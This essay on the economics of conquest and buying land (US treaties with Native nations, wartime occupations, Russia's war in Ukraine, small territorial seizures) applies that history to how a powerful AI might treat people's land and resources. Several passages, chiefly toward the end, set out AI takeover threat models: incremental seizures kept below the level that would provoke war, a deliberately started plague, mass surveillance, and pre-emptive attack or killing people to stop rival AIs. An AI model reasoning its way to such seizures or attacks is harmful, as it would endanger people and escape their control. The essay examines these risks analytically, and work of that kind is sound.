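American leaders knew how destructive a war with Native nations could be. In King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, New England tribes damaged or destroyed over half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of the colony's men died, as Kades recounts in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that the United States could gain nothing from an Indian war except the soil, which it could buy for less. The political writer Pelatiah Webster also thought it "much cheaper to purchase their lands, than to dispossess them by force". In 1790 and 1791, northern Native nations crushed two American expeditions.

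According to *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021), the federal government had concluded by 1790 that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. The government had little money and no standing army, and it feared an invasion from British Canada. Indigenous nations arguably had better weapons, since a bow was more accurate than a gun and quicker to reload. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war over settlements made on Indian land without permission would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He preferred to send troops against the settlers.

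However, the nations could lawfully sell to only one buyer. A 1790 law invalidated any purchase of Indian land not made through a public treaty with the United States. This reduced disputes over whose laws applied to a piece of land, but Kades argues that it also kept prices low by stopping Americans from bidding against one another. Carlos and colleagues point out that in the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, France sold the United States only the exclusive right to deal with the nations of Louisiana, who still owned the land.

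The government had paid about $800 million in total for Indian land by the twentieth century, according to an article from the Independent Institute, a think tank. That is about 40 cents an acre if spread over all of the United States except Alaska and Hawaii. In 1820 the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre. The comparison is crude, because the government made the payments over many decades, but it suggests how much the government, as the only lawful buyer, could gain by reselling the land.

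### Raid or trade

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) examines why relations that began with many treaties later turned to warfare. In its model, as the International Center for Law & Economics summarizes it, two groups claim the same land, and each decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press, they decide whether to bargain or fight.

That decision depends on how difficult each course is. Better weapons make fighting easier for the side that has them, and clear ownership makes bargaining easier for both. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that farming nations in the East had well-defined land rights, which other nations respected. Nations on the Great Plains moved with the bison and found it harder to enforce their claims, so disputes there were harder to settle by treaty.

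Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles in each decade. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. After the army grew during the Civil War of 1861–65, the number of battles rose sharply and treaty-making stopped.

In Fearon's bargaining model, a side that would lose less by fighting gets a better deal, but both sides still gain by avoiding the fight, so easier wars alone do not explain the shift from buying land to seizing it. Anderson and McChesney argue that the people who wanted the land no longer bore the burden of fighting for it. At first, settlers usually had to fight for themselves or rely on a local part-time militia, so they had a reason to look for a peaceful solution. A full-time standing army let them pass the expense to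 taxpayers, and it created officers whose careers depended on war. Jefferson, then on the taxpayers' side, had complained in 1792 of the same split between those who wanted the land and those who paid for the fighting.

This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative and the Independent Institute date its effect to the end of the Civil War. During those decades the frontier also reached the Plains, railways spread and the settler population grew quickly, and any of these changes could have led to more fighting.

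The number of battles is also a poor guide to how much land changed hands by force, because the average fight was small and a single treaty could transfer millions of acres. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* counts more than 1,500 army battles and skirmishes through the end of the nineteenth century, with over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. The army therefore lost about three soldiers per fight, although Indian losses were probably somewhat higher.

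### Threats at the bargaining table

Kades accepts that the United States took little land by direct force. But he calls the choice between raid and trade false, because American negotiators mixed the two. They bluffed, lied, threatened war and showed off their military strength. He illustrates their position with a game in which the two sides can share 10 units if they avoid a war.

| | Nations are tough | Nations are conciliatory |
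|---|---|---|
| **United States is tough** | War: US 2, nations 0 | US 9, nations 1 |
| **United States is conciliatory** | US 3, nations 7 | 5 each |

If either side is sure that the other will be tough, it does better by giving way. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. The United States gets 9 units in one and 3 in the other. Each side tries to convince the other that it won't back down. Bluffs and threats cost the United States much less than a war, and Kades thinks they brought the result much closer to 9.

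Suppose the United States grew stronger and could expect 6 units from a war instead of 2, but would still settle for one unit more than that. The least it would accept in a bargain would then rise from 3 units to 7, and the most the nations could hope for would fall from 7 to 3, without a battle. Anderson and McChesney would still count the result as a treaty.

### From purchase to decree

The Supreme Court weakened the nations' legal claims while the government was still making treaties with them. In 1810 it accepted that Georgia could sell a future right to land that Indians still held. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), it ruled that the nations could occupy their land but could not choose whom to sell it to, on the ground that discovery had given Europeans title. In 1831 it described the Cherokee as a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign one.

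The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the ruling did not save the land. Georgia was determined to remove the Cherokee, whose land was productive and contained gold, and President Andrew Jackson supported the state. In 1835 a group of Cherokee signed a treaty agreeing to leave. Carlos and colleagues write that the treaty was invalid under both Cherokee and American law, yet the army marched those who remained in Georgia to what is now Oklahoma.

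Settlers often occupied land before the law allowed it. In 1820 the smallest plot the government would sell cost $100 in cash, or a hundred days' wages for a farm worker in Massachusetts, so many people settled illegally. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, Washington feared a war with the tribes and had General Josiah Harmar evict settlers from the tribes' land, but more kept coming. Congress authorised the army to remove squatters in 1807, but the army rarely did.

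The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and squatters gained political influence. From 1830 Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they occupied, at the minimum price, and in 1841 it made this right permanent. The government had once thought it cheaper to restrain settlers than to fight a war for them, but it was now rewarding them for occupying land without permission.

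Railway companies also wanted land. In 1862 Congress approved a railway to the Pacific across territory that Indigenous nations still held, and committed the government to extinguishing their title "as rapidly as may be". When builders finished the line in 1869, part of it in Nevada still crossed unceded land. In 1868 federal officials proposed a treaty that would have sold 8 million acres of Osage land directly to a railway company for 20 cents an acre. Settlers who wanted the land got their allies in the House of Representatives to block it.

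Disputes like this turned the House against treaties. The Senate approved treaties, but the House had to fund them and had little say over the land. In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Indian nations by adding one line to a spending bill. It agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, as American Indian magazine's *1871* notes. *Reservations and Federal Power* attributes the House's success partly to how much stronger the federal government had become. After 1871, the government acquired land through presidential orders and ordinary laws.

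### Measuring the loss of bargaining power

Carlos and colleagues tested whether nearby settlers made Indigenous nations give up land sooner. They recorded when, between 1790 and 1871, the United States first acquired any land within the boundaries of each present-day county. They then estimated the chance that a county still entirely Indigenous would lose land in a given decade. Their model multiplies a baseline chance by factors that depend on the number of settlers per square mile in the county, the highest settler density in any neighbouring county, and the county's size.

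Land was more likely to change hands when a neighbouring county had more settlers. In 1860, however, the likelihood rose substantially even in places with no settlers nearby, so pressure from nearby settlers cannot fully explain the transfers. Settlers may also have moved towards land that they expected the government to open soon, in which case their presence did not cause the transfer.

Carlos and colleagues acknowledge that nearby settlers may have raised the price of the nations' land, which could have helped the nations. The speed of the transfers therefore does not show who got the better deal. For evidence about the terms, Carlos and colleagues use the text of the treaties.

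Spirling collected nearly 600 treaties and similar agreements (595, according to Carlos and colleagues) made between the United States and American Indian nations from 1784 to 1911 (*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, 2014). He compared their wording by computer and used principal components analysis to find the main way in which they differed. The original study, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), found that a single scale from less to more harsh captured how much land and other resources the nations had to give up. Words such as "friendship" and "peace" mark the milder end, and "relinquish" and "reservation" mark the harsher end.

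The terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century. The important change came in the 1820s, and Spirling found little evidence that the end of treaty-making in 1871 made a difference. He concludes that particular institutions do little for the weaker side when the other side has overwhelming economic and military power.

The index measures language, so it cannot show whether the government kept its promises or paid a fair price. Some of the change may also reflect a shift in subject, since documents that make peace use milder words than those that transfer land. The average also hides regional differences. Still, terms worsened in the 1820s, about two decades before battles began to outnumber treaties, so the nations were already getting worse deals while the United States was still mostly bargaining.

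### Michigan and California

In 1838 officials were pressing Indigenous communities in Michigan to move west. Most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people ever went. In 1850 about 6,000 still lived in the state, some on land they had bought at public auctions with money saved from treaty payments. They had already given up a lot of territory but had avoided the forced removal that the Cherokee suffered.

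Carlos and colleagues think this was probably because Michigan's soil and climate made its land less attractive to white settlers. The communities in Michigan could hardly have defeated the army that marched the Cherokee west, but settlers had less to gain from removing them. So a holder much weaker than a potential taker can be fairly safe if the taker has better land to go to.

California shows how such protection can end. In 1851 and early 1852, federal officials signed 18 treaties with more than 100 nations. The nations gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million, or 11% of the total. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and sealed them, and they stayed secret until 1905. The nations lost the 8.5 million acres too. An 1851 act of Congress had given people in California with Mexican or Spanish land titles two years to register them, and no tribe did.

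John Weller, a senator from California, explained that the reservations included land with valuable minerals. Miners would enter them as soon as digging there became more profitable than digging elsewhere, he said, and "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". The supply of good mining land outside the reservations protected them, but would do so only until the best of it ran out. The same reasoning applies to an AI choosing between mining an asteroid and taking a city's ore.

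The government and the Native nations often renegotiated even ratified treaties, mostly because Americans had broken the earlier terms, and the new treaties usually left the nations with less land. The government reduced the Sioux reservation in the Dakotas after prospectors found minerals there. It acquired land in some present-day counties on five separate occasions. The government was growing stronger, and no outside power could make it keep its earlier agreements.

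### The myth of an empty continent

Carlos and colleagues use the term "pristine myth" for the mistaken belief that North America was an almost untouched wilderness before Europeans came. Their example is that histories of American growth often begin with a vast supply of free land. Estimates of the population north of urban Mexico at that time range from 1.2 million to 18 million. One canal system in what is now Arizona carried enough water for an estimated 10,000 acres. A French traveller in 1669 reported six square miles of cornfields around each Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) village.

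By the middle of the eighteenth century, even settlers accepted that Indian nations owned any land they had not sold, and the early federal government signed treaties on that basis. In the 1810 Supreme Court case, however, a lawyer argued that Indians had no real title and merely occupied the land to hunt. In fact, the Cherokee, whose land was at stake, were farmers. Americans found it easier to describe land as empty once they no longer had to fear the people living on it. An AI that recognised only claims backed by force could likewise stop recognising people's claims as it grew stronger.

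### How far the comparison applies to an AI

The most relevant finding is probably that a buyer can start seizing what it used to buy without any change in what it wants. The United States wanted land in both 1790 and 1870, but by 1870 it would lose less by ignoring the people who held it. An AI that bought resources peacefully while it was weak would therefore give people little evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

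But disease gave Europeans much of their advantage in North America. Kades reports that the first epidemics usually killed at least 80% or 90% of the people in a community, and that the Indigenous population of New England fell from about 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 by 1675. Europeans had partial immunity because their ancestors had lived with these diseases for centuries, but they could not control where the diseases spread. Without the epidemics, they might have had to keep paying for land much longer, and on terms better for the sellers. An AI would be immune to human diseases, but it could not count on an accidental plague to weaken people. It would have to start one deliberately or gain its advantage in some other way.

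A closer parallel may be settlers' effect on wild game. Kades describes how farms and livestock displaced the forests and animals that nearby nations depended on for food. Land near a settlement became less useful to the people defending it, even though no one had attacked them. If an AI's industry polluted or overheated the land around it, residents would similarly have less reason to stay and fight.

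The nations were also safer while European powers competed for the continent, because each power worried that the nations might join a rival. The French withdrawal after 1763 removed one possible ally. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains says that the balance of population swung towards European Americans after 1812, and that land became "a buyer's market". Several rival AIs might give people similar bargaining power, but people could lose it if one AI won or the rivals made peace.

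The newcomers' aims also mattered. Kades suggests that the French had more peaceful relations with Indigenous nations than the British did because French fur traders relied on Indigenous trappers. British farmers wanted to clear the forests where the nations hunted. This fits the earlier finding that a stronger side may keep people while it needs their work, but will want to replace them when it has a better use for their land. An AI that needed skilled workers would be more like the fur traders, and one that only wanted sites for solar panels more like the farmers.

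The United States also differed from a single AI because it was made up of many agents. Presidents tried to hold squatters back and mostly failed, because the squatters gained from taking land that the whole country would have to fight for. One AI that controlled all its copies could keep an agreement more reliably if it chose to. A world with many competing AIs might have the same problem as the United States, since one AI's promise to leave a city alone would not bind the others.

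The settlers had no empty land to turn to, which is the most important difference between their situation and that of an AI choosing between a city and an asteroid. Indigenous nations claimed the entire continent, so a farmer who left one nation's land alone usually settled on land that another had already lost. We cannot tell from this how the settlers would have treated the nations if there had been an uninhabited continent nearby. Michigan and California suggest that settlers did leave the nations' land alone for a time when easier land was available elsewhere. Space contains far more matter than the American frontier did, so this protection might last much longer with an AI. But a family could reach the frontier by wagon and start farming, whereas an AI would need rockets and factories before it could get any metal from an asteroid.

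## Conquest of populated and empty territory since 1914

American settlers mostly wanted land and had little use for the people already living on it. The armies that occupied industrial countries in the twentieth century wanted coal, steel, food and money, and they needed the people there to keep producing them. These occupations left good records, so scholars can compare what the occupiers took with what they spent. States have also kept seizing uninhabited places, although another state usually claims them.

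### What occupiers collected

Many scholars of international relations have thought that conquering a modern country is no longer profitable, because nationalism leads the population to strike, sabotage and rebel until the occupier spends more on keeping order than it collects. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) tested this idea against five occupations of industrial societies.

| Occupation | Years | Did it pay, according to Liberman? |
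|---|---|---|
| Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg | 1914–18 | Not significantly |
| France and Belgium in the Ruhr and Rhineland | 1923–24 | Not in the first phase |
| Japan in its empire | 1910–45 | Yes |
| Germany in western Europe | 1940–44 | Yes |
| The Soviet Union in eastern Europe | 1945–89 | Yes, on balance |

Liberman compared what an occupier extracted with what it could raise from its own people. If a state at war uses 40% of its own output for the war and takes 20% of a conquered country's output, it gets half as much from each unit of the conquered country's output as from each unit of its own. He thought it conservative to value a conquered country, economically, at half a committed ally.

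How much an occupier could extract depended mostly on its ruthlessness. French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in 1923 to collect reparations, but German workers stopped work with their government's support, and the occupiers at first extracted little. Liberman blames this failure, and Germany's in Belgium during the First World War, on occupiers who were not harsh enough. He also argues that modern economies make harshness more effective, because people in cities grow no food, so an occupier can make them work or starve, and because cameras and databases help the police more than they help the resistance. An AI that needed human workers could also control their food and use surveillance, and it might be able to watch everyone at once.

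Occupied France shows how much an occupier can take. In *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White describe France's payments to Germany between 1940 and 1944 as among the largest international transfers on record. Using a model of economic growth, they estimate that the payments required the French to consume 16% less for twenty years. Without discounting, that adds up to more than three years' consumption, for an occupation of about four years. Germany also added substantially to the burden by drafting French workers and controlling wages and prices. These figures measure what France lost, and Germany may have gained less.

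Liberman asks only whether an occupier can extract wealth from an industrial society, so he leaves out the cost of the conquest itself, sanctions by other countries, and any military advantage from holding the territory. He accepts that conquest usually loses money once the fighting and the reactions of rival states are included. Suppose it takes 60 units to conquer a country that then yields 20 a year. The conqueror has to hold it for more than three years to come out ahead, but Liberman's method would count the 20 units as a gain from the first year.

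His findings therefore apply best to an AI that has already taken over and still needs people to work for it, and much less to an AI deciding whether to attack.

### Easy countries and hard ones

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) objects that Liberman's cases are mostly the easy ones. They include a country only if an invader defeated it and gained enough control to try to extract something. People who would resist an occupation are also likely to fight hard against an invasion, so their countries tend to be missing. Brooks gives the example of Britain, which Germany never managed to invade. A German occupation there would probably have met much more resistance than the one in France, which fell in 1940.

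An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that five of ten countries would submit to an occupier and yield 20 units each, while the other five would resist so strongly that the occupier would lose 10 units on each. The average across all ten is a gain of 5 units. But if invaders conquer four of the first five and only one of the others, the average among occupied countries is 14.

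Conquerors also choose easy targets, and an AI could do the same. A strong enough AI would not have to, because it could also defeat countries that are hard to conquer. It would then have to decide whether their people were worth the trouble of governing, and we can't tell from Liberman's cases whether they would be.

Brooks also disputes the Soviet case, the only one of the five from after the Second World War. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany right after the war but very little from the other countries it occupied. Later it was paying to keep its empire. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, put the cost of the whole empire at up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64% of that cost, or just under 2% of national product. In 1988 a report that shocked the Soviet premier estimated the subsidy to the eastern European allies at $17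 billion a year.

Liberman replies that the eastern European countries spent more than the subsidies on their own armies, which served the Soviet Union. Brooks doubts that those armies were loyal enough to be worth it. Soviet troops intervened against unrest on a large scale only three times, which Liberman takes as a sign that control was cheap. Brooks thinks it could equally mean that the troops already stationed there deterred unrest, in which case their upkeep was part of the cost of control. Those troops are hard to separate from the ones facing the West. Brooks's argument seems stronger, since Soviet leaders themselves came to see the empire as an expensive burden and gave it up.

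### Wealth that an army can't carry away

Brooks also thinks that the most advanced economies have become less profitable to conquer even if nobody resists. An invader can ship home grain or machinery, but many modern machines are of little use without the people trained to run them, and much of a modern country's wealth lies in what its people know how to do. The Soviet Union took many German scientists after 1945, but it could hardly have taken the whole workforce.

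Conquest also deters investors, because the new ruler might confiscate what they build. Brooks takes this point from Olson, who counted foreign invaders among the roving bandits. Brooks expects the damage to be greatest in countries that depend on risky new inventions. The conqueror could invest its own money there, but would then have less to invest at home.

Companies have also spread their production over many countries. In the 1990s Nike kept its management and research in Oregon and made everything abroad, so an invader would have had to conquer more than one country to capture both its research department and its factories. Brooks does not think any single argument of this kind is decisive, and he relies on them taken together. They are deductions rather than measurements.

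Most of the obstacles that human conquerors face would matter less to a superintelligence. It would bring its own knowledge and would not have to attract investors. If it took over everywhere at once, it would control every stage of production. A weaker AI that seized a single country would be in much the same position as a human conqueror. It might capture a chip factory that depended on chemicals, spare parts and engineers from half a dozen other countries.

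### Russia in Ukraine

By early 2025 Russia occupied about 20% of Ukraine. In *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine*, Kosenko and Liberman (2025) describe the occupation as thoroughly ruthless, with torture, kidnapping and arbitrary killing. Liberman had earlier found that ruthless occupiers could profit, but he and Kosenko expect Russia to gain little from the territory, even before counting the cost of the war. They say the outcome depends chiefly on how much the conquest destroys and how many people resist or flee.

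Before 2014, 11.4 million people lived in the five regions that Russia now partly or wholly occupies. Kosenko and Liberman estimate that at most 5 million still live under its rule. Those who stayed tend to be older, less educated and in worse health. All of the regions except Crimea are short of workers, and Russia could bring in settlers only by taking workers from elsewhere in Russia.

Crimea and Donetsk show how much damage the fighting did. Russia took Crimea in 2014 almost without a battle, and the peninsula has since lost about 17% of its population and 16% of its output. In Donetsk, where there has been heavy fighting for years, the occupied part produced about $3 billion in 2024, less than a fifth of what an equal share of the region produced in its last year under Ukraine. Occupied Donetsk mined 2.9 million tonnes of coal in 2022, compared with 37.8 million for the whole region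 in 2013. Crimea's results look somewhat better than they otherwise would because Russia spent over $10 billion on construction subsidies there in the first five years.

In 2023, Russian federal subsidies made up 90% of the budgets of the four regions other than Crimea. Grain has been the main exception to the losses, since much of the farmland and many of the railways in the south survived, but grain from the occupied land brought in less than 1% of Russia's agricultural export revenue.

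Kosenko and Liberman's low estimate of Russia's direct war spending is $200 billion. If Russia could take everything occupied Donetsk produces, it would need 67 years to recover that sum at the 2024 rate of output. This comparison is a little unfair because the spending also went toward capturing other territory, but most of that territory depends on subsidies too.

Russia Matters' *4 Years Later* (2026) reports that Russia has captured about 29,000 square miles of Ukraine since February 2022. By one estimate, Russia holds about 40% of Ukraine's metal resources. By February 2026 it had also occupied Shevchenko, the site of one of Ukraine's largest lithium deposits. The minerals can stay in the ground until the war ends, so these deposits may turn out to be worth more than the ruined towns above them.

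Russia has also been seizing property at home. Since the full-scale war began, its prosecutors have taken more than 500 firms, most of them Russian-owned. The prosecutor-general claims to have recovered assets worth 2.4 trillion roubles, or roughly $30 billion. Because no army defended those firms, the government got factories and shopping centres with little more than court papers, while it was losing hundreds of thousands of soldiers to capture ruined territory in Ukraine. This suggests that an AI's power relative to the owner's matters more than whether somebody owns the thing it wants.

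### Adding up the cost of the war

The economists Henderson and Sullivan estimate in Defense News (2026) that the war in Ukraine had cost Russia about $2.5 trillion after four years, more than its yearly output of $2.2 trillion.

| Item | How they estimate it | Cost in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 325,000 at $2.6 million each | $845 |
| Wounded or missing | 875,000 at $270,000 each | $236 |
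| Equipment | Reported losses of tanks, aircraft and so on | $125 |
| Operations | $3.1 billion a month | $149 |
| Lost output | $281 billion a year | $1,124 |

The value for each death comes from choices people make about small risks. Americans will pay about $140 on average to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people would together pay $14 million to prevent one expected death. Henderson and Sullivan scale this down because income per person in Russia is 18.3% of the American level. For lost output, they rely on a study that compares professional forecasts of the Russian economy from before and after the invasion.

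The total could be too high or too low. Estimates of Russian deaths vary widely. Russia Matters cites a count of 219,000 by August 2025 from two independent Russian news outlets, which would lower the total to about $2.2 trillion. The total probably also includes some double counting, because the value people put on their lives includes the income they expect to earn. On the other hand, it excludes the $340 billion in frozen Russian assets that Henderson and Sullivan mention.

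They divide the total by the 28,000 square miles they credit Russia with gaining and get about $90 million per square mile. Few buyers would pay that for farmland, mined fields and wrecked towns. But Henderson and Sullivan point out that Putin has personally borne little of the cost, and Russia Matters declines to calculate a net result because nobody knows how he values each gain and loss. He resembles the settlers Jefferson complained about, who also left most of the cost to others. A single AI that owned its whole army could not pass its losses on to others, so it might be more careful than Putin has been.

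### Firms under occupation

Onyshchenko, Tsapin and Yaremko (2026) studied how the occupation affected individual Ukrainian firms by matching company accounts with records of who controlled each postal area in 2022 and 2023. They compared firms in occupied areas with firms that Russia never reached. Sales and employment dipped during short occupations, then recovered after Ukraine regained control. Firms under long occupation suffered large, lasting losses in both, and these losses grew over time.

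The firms' capital changed in much the same way whether or not they were occupied, so bombed buildings and looted machines probably do not explain the losses. Onyshchenko and colleagues think the losses came mainly from a lack of local customers, broken supply chains and uncertainty about laws and institutions. This does not fit easily with the destruction of cities such as Mariupol, where the war ruined over 90% of the buildings. Perhaps firms that lost everything stopped filing accounts, or much of the occupied territory escaped the worst shelling.

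If they are right, occupied land often still has usable buildings and machines but lacks customers, suppliers and reliable courts. Russia needs all three to make the land profitable. An AI with its own supply chain might need only the buildings, the machines and a power line.

### Land where nobody lives

Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) counts states' attempts to take land, so it can show how often they try and what kind of land they choose, which case studies of occupations cannot. It includes a case when a state's forces occupy land that another state holds, with the intention of keeping it. This excludes raids and temporary occupations. Altman also recorded each territory's size, whether anyone lived there and whether soldiers were defending it.

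Attempts to conquer whole countries became rare after 1945, but attempts to conquer parts of countries stayed far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often occupied a small area and tried to avoid a war, a move diplomats call a fait accompli. They have increasingly picked places with few people and no garrison. By the 1990s, attempts on unpopulated territory outnumbered attempts on populated territory.

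Altman has since extended the data. According to New Books Network's summary of his book *Taking Territory* (2026), they now include 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about five every three years. Small seizures have continued while large ones have become less common.

Altman finds that seizures of small, thinly populated places have not declined, while larger conquests have. Empty land therefore makes up a bigger share of seizures largely because states have given up on other attacks. We have little reason to think that governments that wanted a city took an island instead, so the bigger share is less reassuring than it first seems for people who live near a resource-seeking AI.

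The empty places in these data also differ from unclaimed matter, because another state holds or claims them. In 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, which both countries claimed. The reef was under water at high tide, so nobody had to leave, and the Philippines protested but did not fight. China later turned the reef into an artificial island with a runway.

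Empty land can also be hard to hold. India and Pakistan have kept soldiers on or near the Siachen Glacier in the Himalayas since 1984, at heights where nobody lives. Cold, altitude and avalanches have killed more of them than fighting has. An AI using unclaimed matter in space would have to work in even harsher conditions, though machines would cope with them better than soldiers do.

### Taking a little at a time

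A fait accompli works when the victim would lose more by fighting than it could expect to recover. Suppose an AI takes part of the 100 units of land that people hold. They would lose 20 units by going to war and have an even chance of recovering what was taken. If the AI took 30 units, fighting would recover 15 on average, so they would not fight. They would fight only if it took more than 40.

An AI that knew this could take 39 units, then another 39, then the remaining 22, and never face a war. People could stop it only by treating the first seizure as the start of a plan to take everything. They would then compare the 20 units they would lose by fighting with half of 100, and fight at once. But it would be hard to tell whether the AI had such a plan, since one that wanted only 39 units would begin the same way.

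A state that seizes territory can also misjudge how the victim will respond. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, fewer than 2,000 people lived there, and only a small party of British marines defended the islands. Argentina's military government did not expect Britain to send a fleet across the Atlantic, and about 900 people died in the war that followed. According to New Books Network, Altman found that such miscalculations have started many of the wars since 1945.

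Many scholars attribute the decline of conquest to an international norm against changing borders by force. Altman thinks states are restrained more by the wish to avoid war, because small seizures have not declined along with large ones. An AI that did not fear war would lack that reason to take only empty places such as reefs and glaciers.

### Few seizures are about resources

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that neither the material value of land nor its ethnic ties largely explains which land states have tried to seize since 1945. They argue that officers often seize small pieces of disputed land to gain attention that can help them win promotion or political office. This happens especially where the military has a lot of political power.

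An AI would have no such career to advance, so most modern land seizures are weak evidence about what it would do. They do show that governments today seldom treat conquest as a way to get materials, probably in part because they can buy them on the world market. An AI that could not own money, or whose bank accounts a government could freeze, would lack an alternative to conquest unless it had its own mine.

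Oil should be one of the resources most worth seizing, because it is valuable, sells almost anywhere, and can be extracted by a small workforce. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), the economists Caselli, Morelli and Rohner used the distance between oilfields and borders to test whether oil makes armed conflict between neighbours more likely. Since the Second World War, conflict has been more likely when one of two neighbours has oil close to the border. When both have oil, conflict has been more likely if one side's fields are much closer to the border than the other's.

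This may be because an attacker can capture an oil field just over the border without conquering the rest of the country, so it gains the same oil with much less fighting. For an AI, the equivalent might be a power station far from the people who would defend it.

The political scientist Emily Meierding is more sceptical. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), she looked for wars that a state started simply to grab oil and found none. In her account, would-be conquerors face four obstacles: invasion damages the wells, local people resist, other countries retaliate, and foreign companies refuse to invest. The closest cases are Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies in 1941–42 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. She argues that both governments feared for their survival and saw no other way out.

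These two findings are compatible. Most of the conflicts that Caselli and his colleagues count stopped well short of full war, and oil near a border can start a quarrel without making conquest worthwhile. Meierding's two cases also matter for AI because they suggest that a desperate actor may try a seizure that a secure one would reject. Japan acted after the United States, its main supplier, had cut off its oil. It captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, but American submarines later sank so many of its tankers that by 1945 very little oil was reaching Japan.

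Coe and Markowitz's *Crude Calculations* (2021) asks why powerful countries no longer conquer weak ones whose wealth would be easy to extract. It first argues that a rich country is more productive, so it gives up more output for every soldier it uses, much as the more productive side does in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model.

Suppose an oilfield would bring in $5 billion a year and occupying it would take 100,000 soldiers. If each soldier could otherwise produce $10,000 a year, the occupation would cost $1 billion a year and make a profit. If each could produce $100,000, it would cost $10 billion and lose money. But more productive countries also tend to have better weapons. If the richer country needed only 20,000 soldiers, the cost would fall to $2 billion and the occupation would be profitable again. In the contest models, the result likewise depends on whether mining or fighting improves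 faster. An AI whose machines could earn far more elsewhere would ignore the oilfield unless it could hold the field with almost no machines.

### A conqueror that needs no workers or trade

Nearly nine tenths of Henderson and Sullivan's total comes from human casualties and lost output. An AI that fought with machines and traded with nobody could avoid most of that. It would still have to pay $274 billion for equipment and operations. Losing a $50,000 robot for each of Russia's 1.2 million casualties would add another $60 billion.

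| | Total cost | Cost per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, as Henderson and Sullivan estimate it | about $2,480 billion | about $140,000 |
| The same war fought with robots and no lost output | about $334 billion | about $19,000 |

American farmland sells for a little over $4,000 an acre on average, so even the cheaper war would cost more than four times as much per acre as buying that land. At roughly $1 a watt, $334 billion would also pay for about 330 gigawatts of solar power, around six times the capacity of all of Ukraine's power stations before the war. However, these figures come from a war in which the armies were fairly evenly matched because other countries armed Ukraine. An AI with a large advantage would lose far less equipment and might win in days.

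Sanctions would also matter less to such an AI once it made its own chips, because nobody could then punish it by cutting off its supply. Russia's imports of processors and other computer chips have fallen by 84% since before the war, according to Russia Matters. Until it made its own, the AI would depend on the same few chip suppliers, and losing them could slow it more than losing oil revenue has slowed Russia.

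The finding about workers fleeing changes most when the conqueror is an AI. Kosenko and Liberman count the loss of more than 6 million people as one reason the territory will be unprofitable, but an AI that wanted only the land might prefer that they leave. The remaining resistance would then come from people who could not leave.

Even if a power station survives the fighting, an AI that seized it might get no electricity from it for years. Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Its six reactors survived, but they stopped supplying the grid that September and had not resumed by the end of 2025, because fighting kept cutting the power lines and had drained the reservoir that supplied cooling water.

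## Removing possible rivals before they can compete

An AI with its own mines and power stations in space might still have a reason to attack people, even if it wanted nothing they own. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if people alone were not. He thinks killing everyone would probably be easier than protecting everything the AI builds from whatever people might create next. He also thinks it would be easier than watching people closely enough to stop every such project while they tried to evade surveillance.

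This argument still applies even if resources in space are easy to obtain. A rival could compete for the asteroids and sunlight too, so the more an AI expected to gain from space, the more it could lose to that rival.

### Guarding people instead of killing them

Several people who replied to Soares thought he had overestimated how hard it would be to keep watch on people. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find it hard to rule out a threat from people without killing them. But he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and still keep the chance of people causing it serious trouble much less than one in a billion. Another commenter imagines several superintelligent police for every person, who could also help run people's homes and infrastructure.

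An AI might not have to watch everyone if it controlled what people would need to build a rival. One commenter points out that it could take all the specialised chips used to train AIs without killing anybody, and that the further ahead it was by then, the less it would have to fear from an AI built without them. Another suggests that it could destroy all human technology, since eight billion people living as their ancestors did 200,000 years ago would not build a superintelligence any time soon. This would do far more harm than taking only the chips. The commenter admits that it could be nearly as deadly as killing people directly, because most people need global supply chains to survive.

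These replies are convincing if the AI already controls the planet. But while people still held the data centres, the AI would have to fight them for the chips, and they could try to build a rival during the fight.

### Why a promise might not be enough

People could promise never to build another superintelligence, but Fearon noted that a side that is growing stronger may not keep its promises. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out when this leads to war.

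Suppose an AI and people share 100 units of output a year. If they fought today, the AI would have a 70% chance of winning everything, and the war would permanently reduce output by 20%. Fighting would therefore give the AI an average of 56 units a year (70% of 80) and people 24. Both would do better with a deal that gave the AI 60 and people 40.

Now suppose people will have a second superintelligence on their side by next year, raising their chance of winning from 30% to 70%. They could then expect 56 units from fighting, so they would no longer settle for 40. The AI can see that it will soon have at most 44, so it does better by attacking now.

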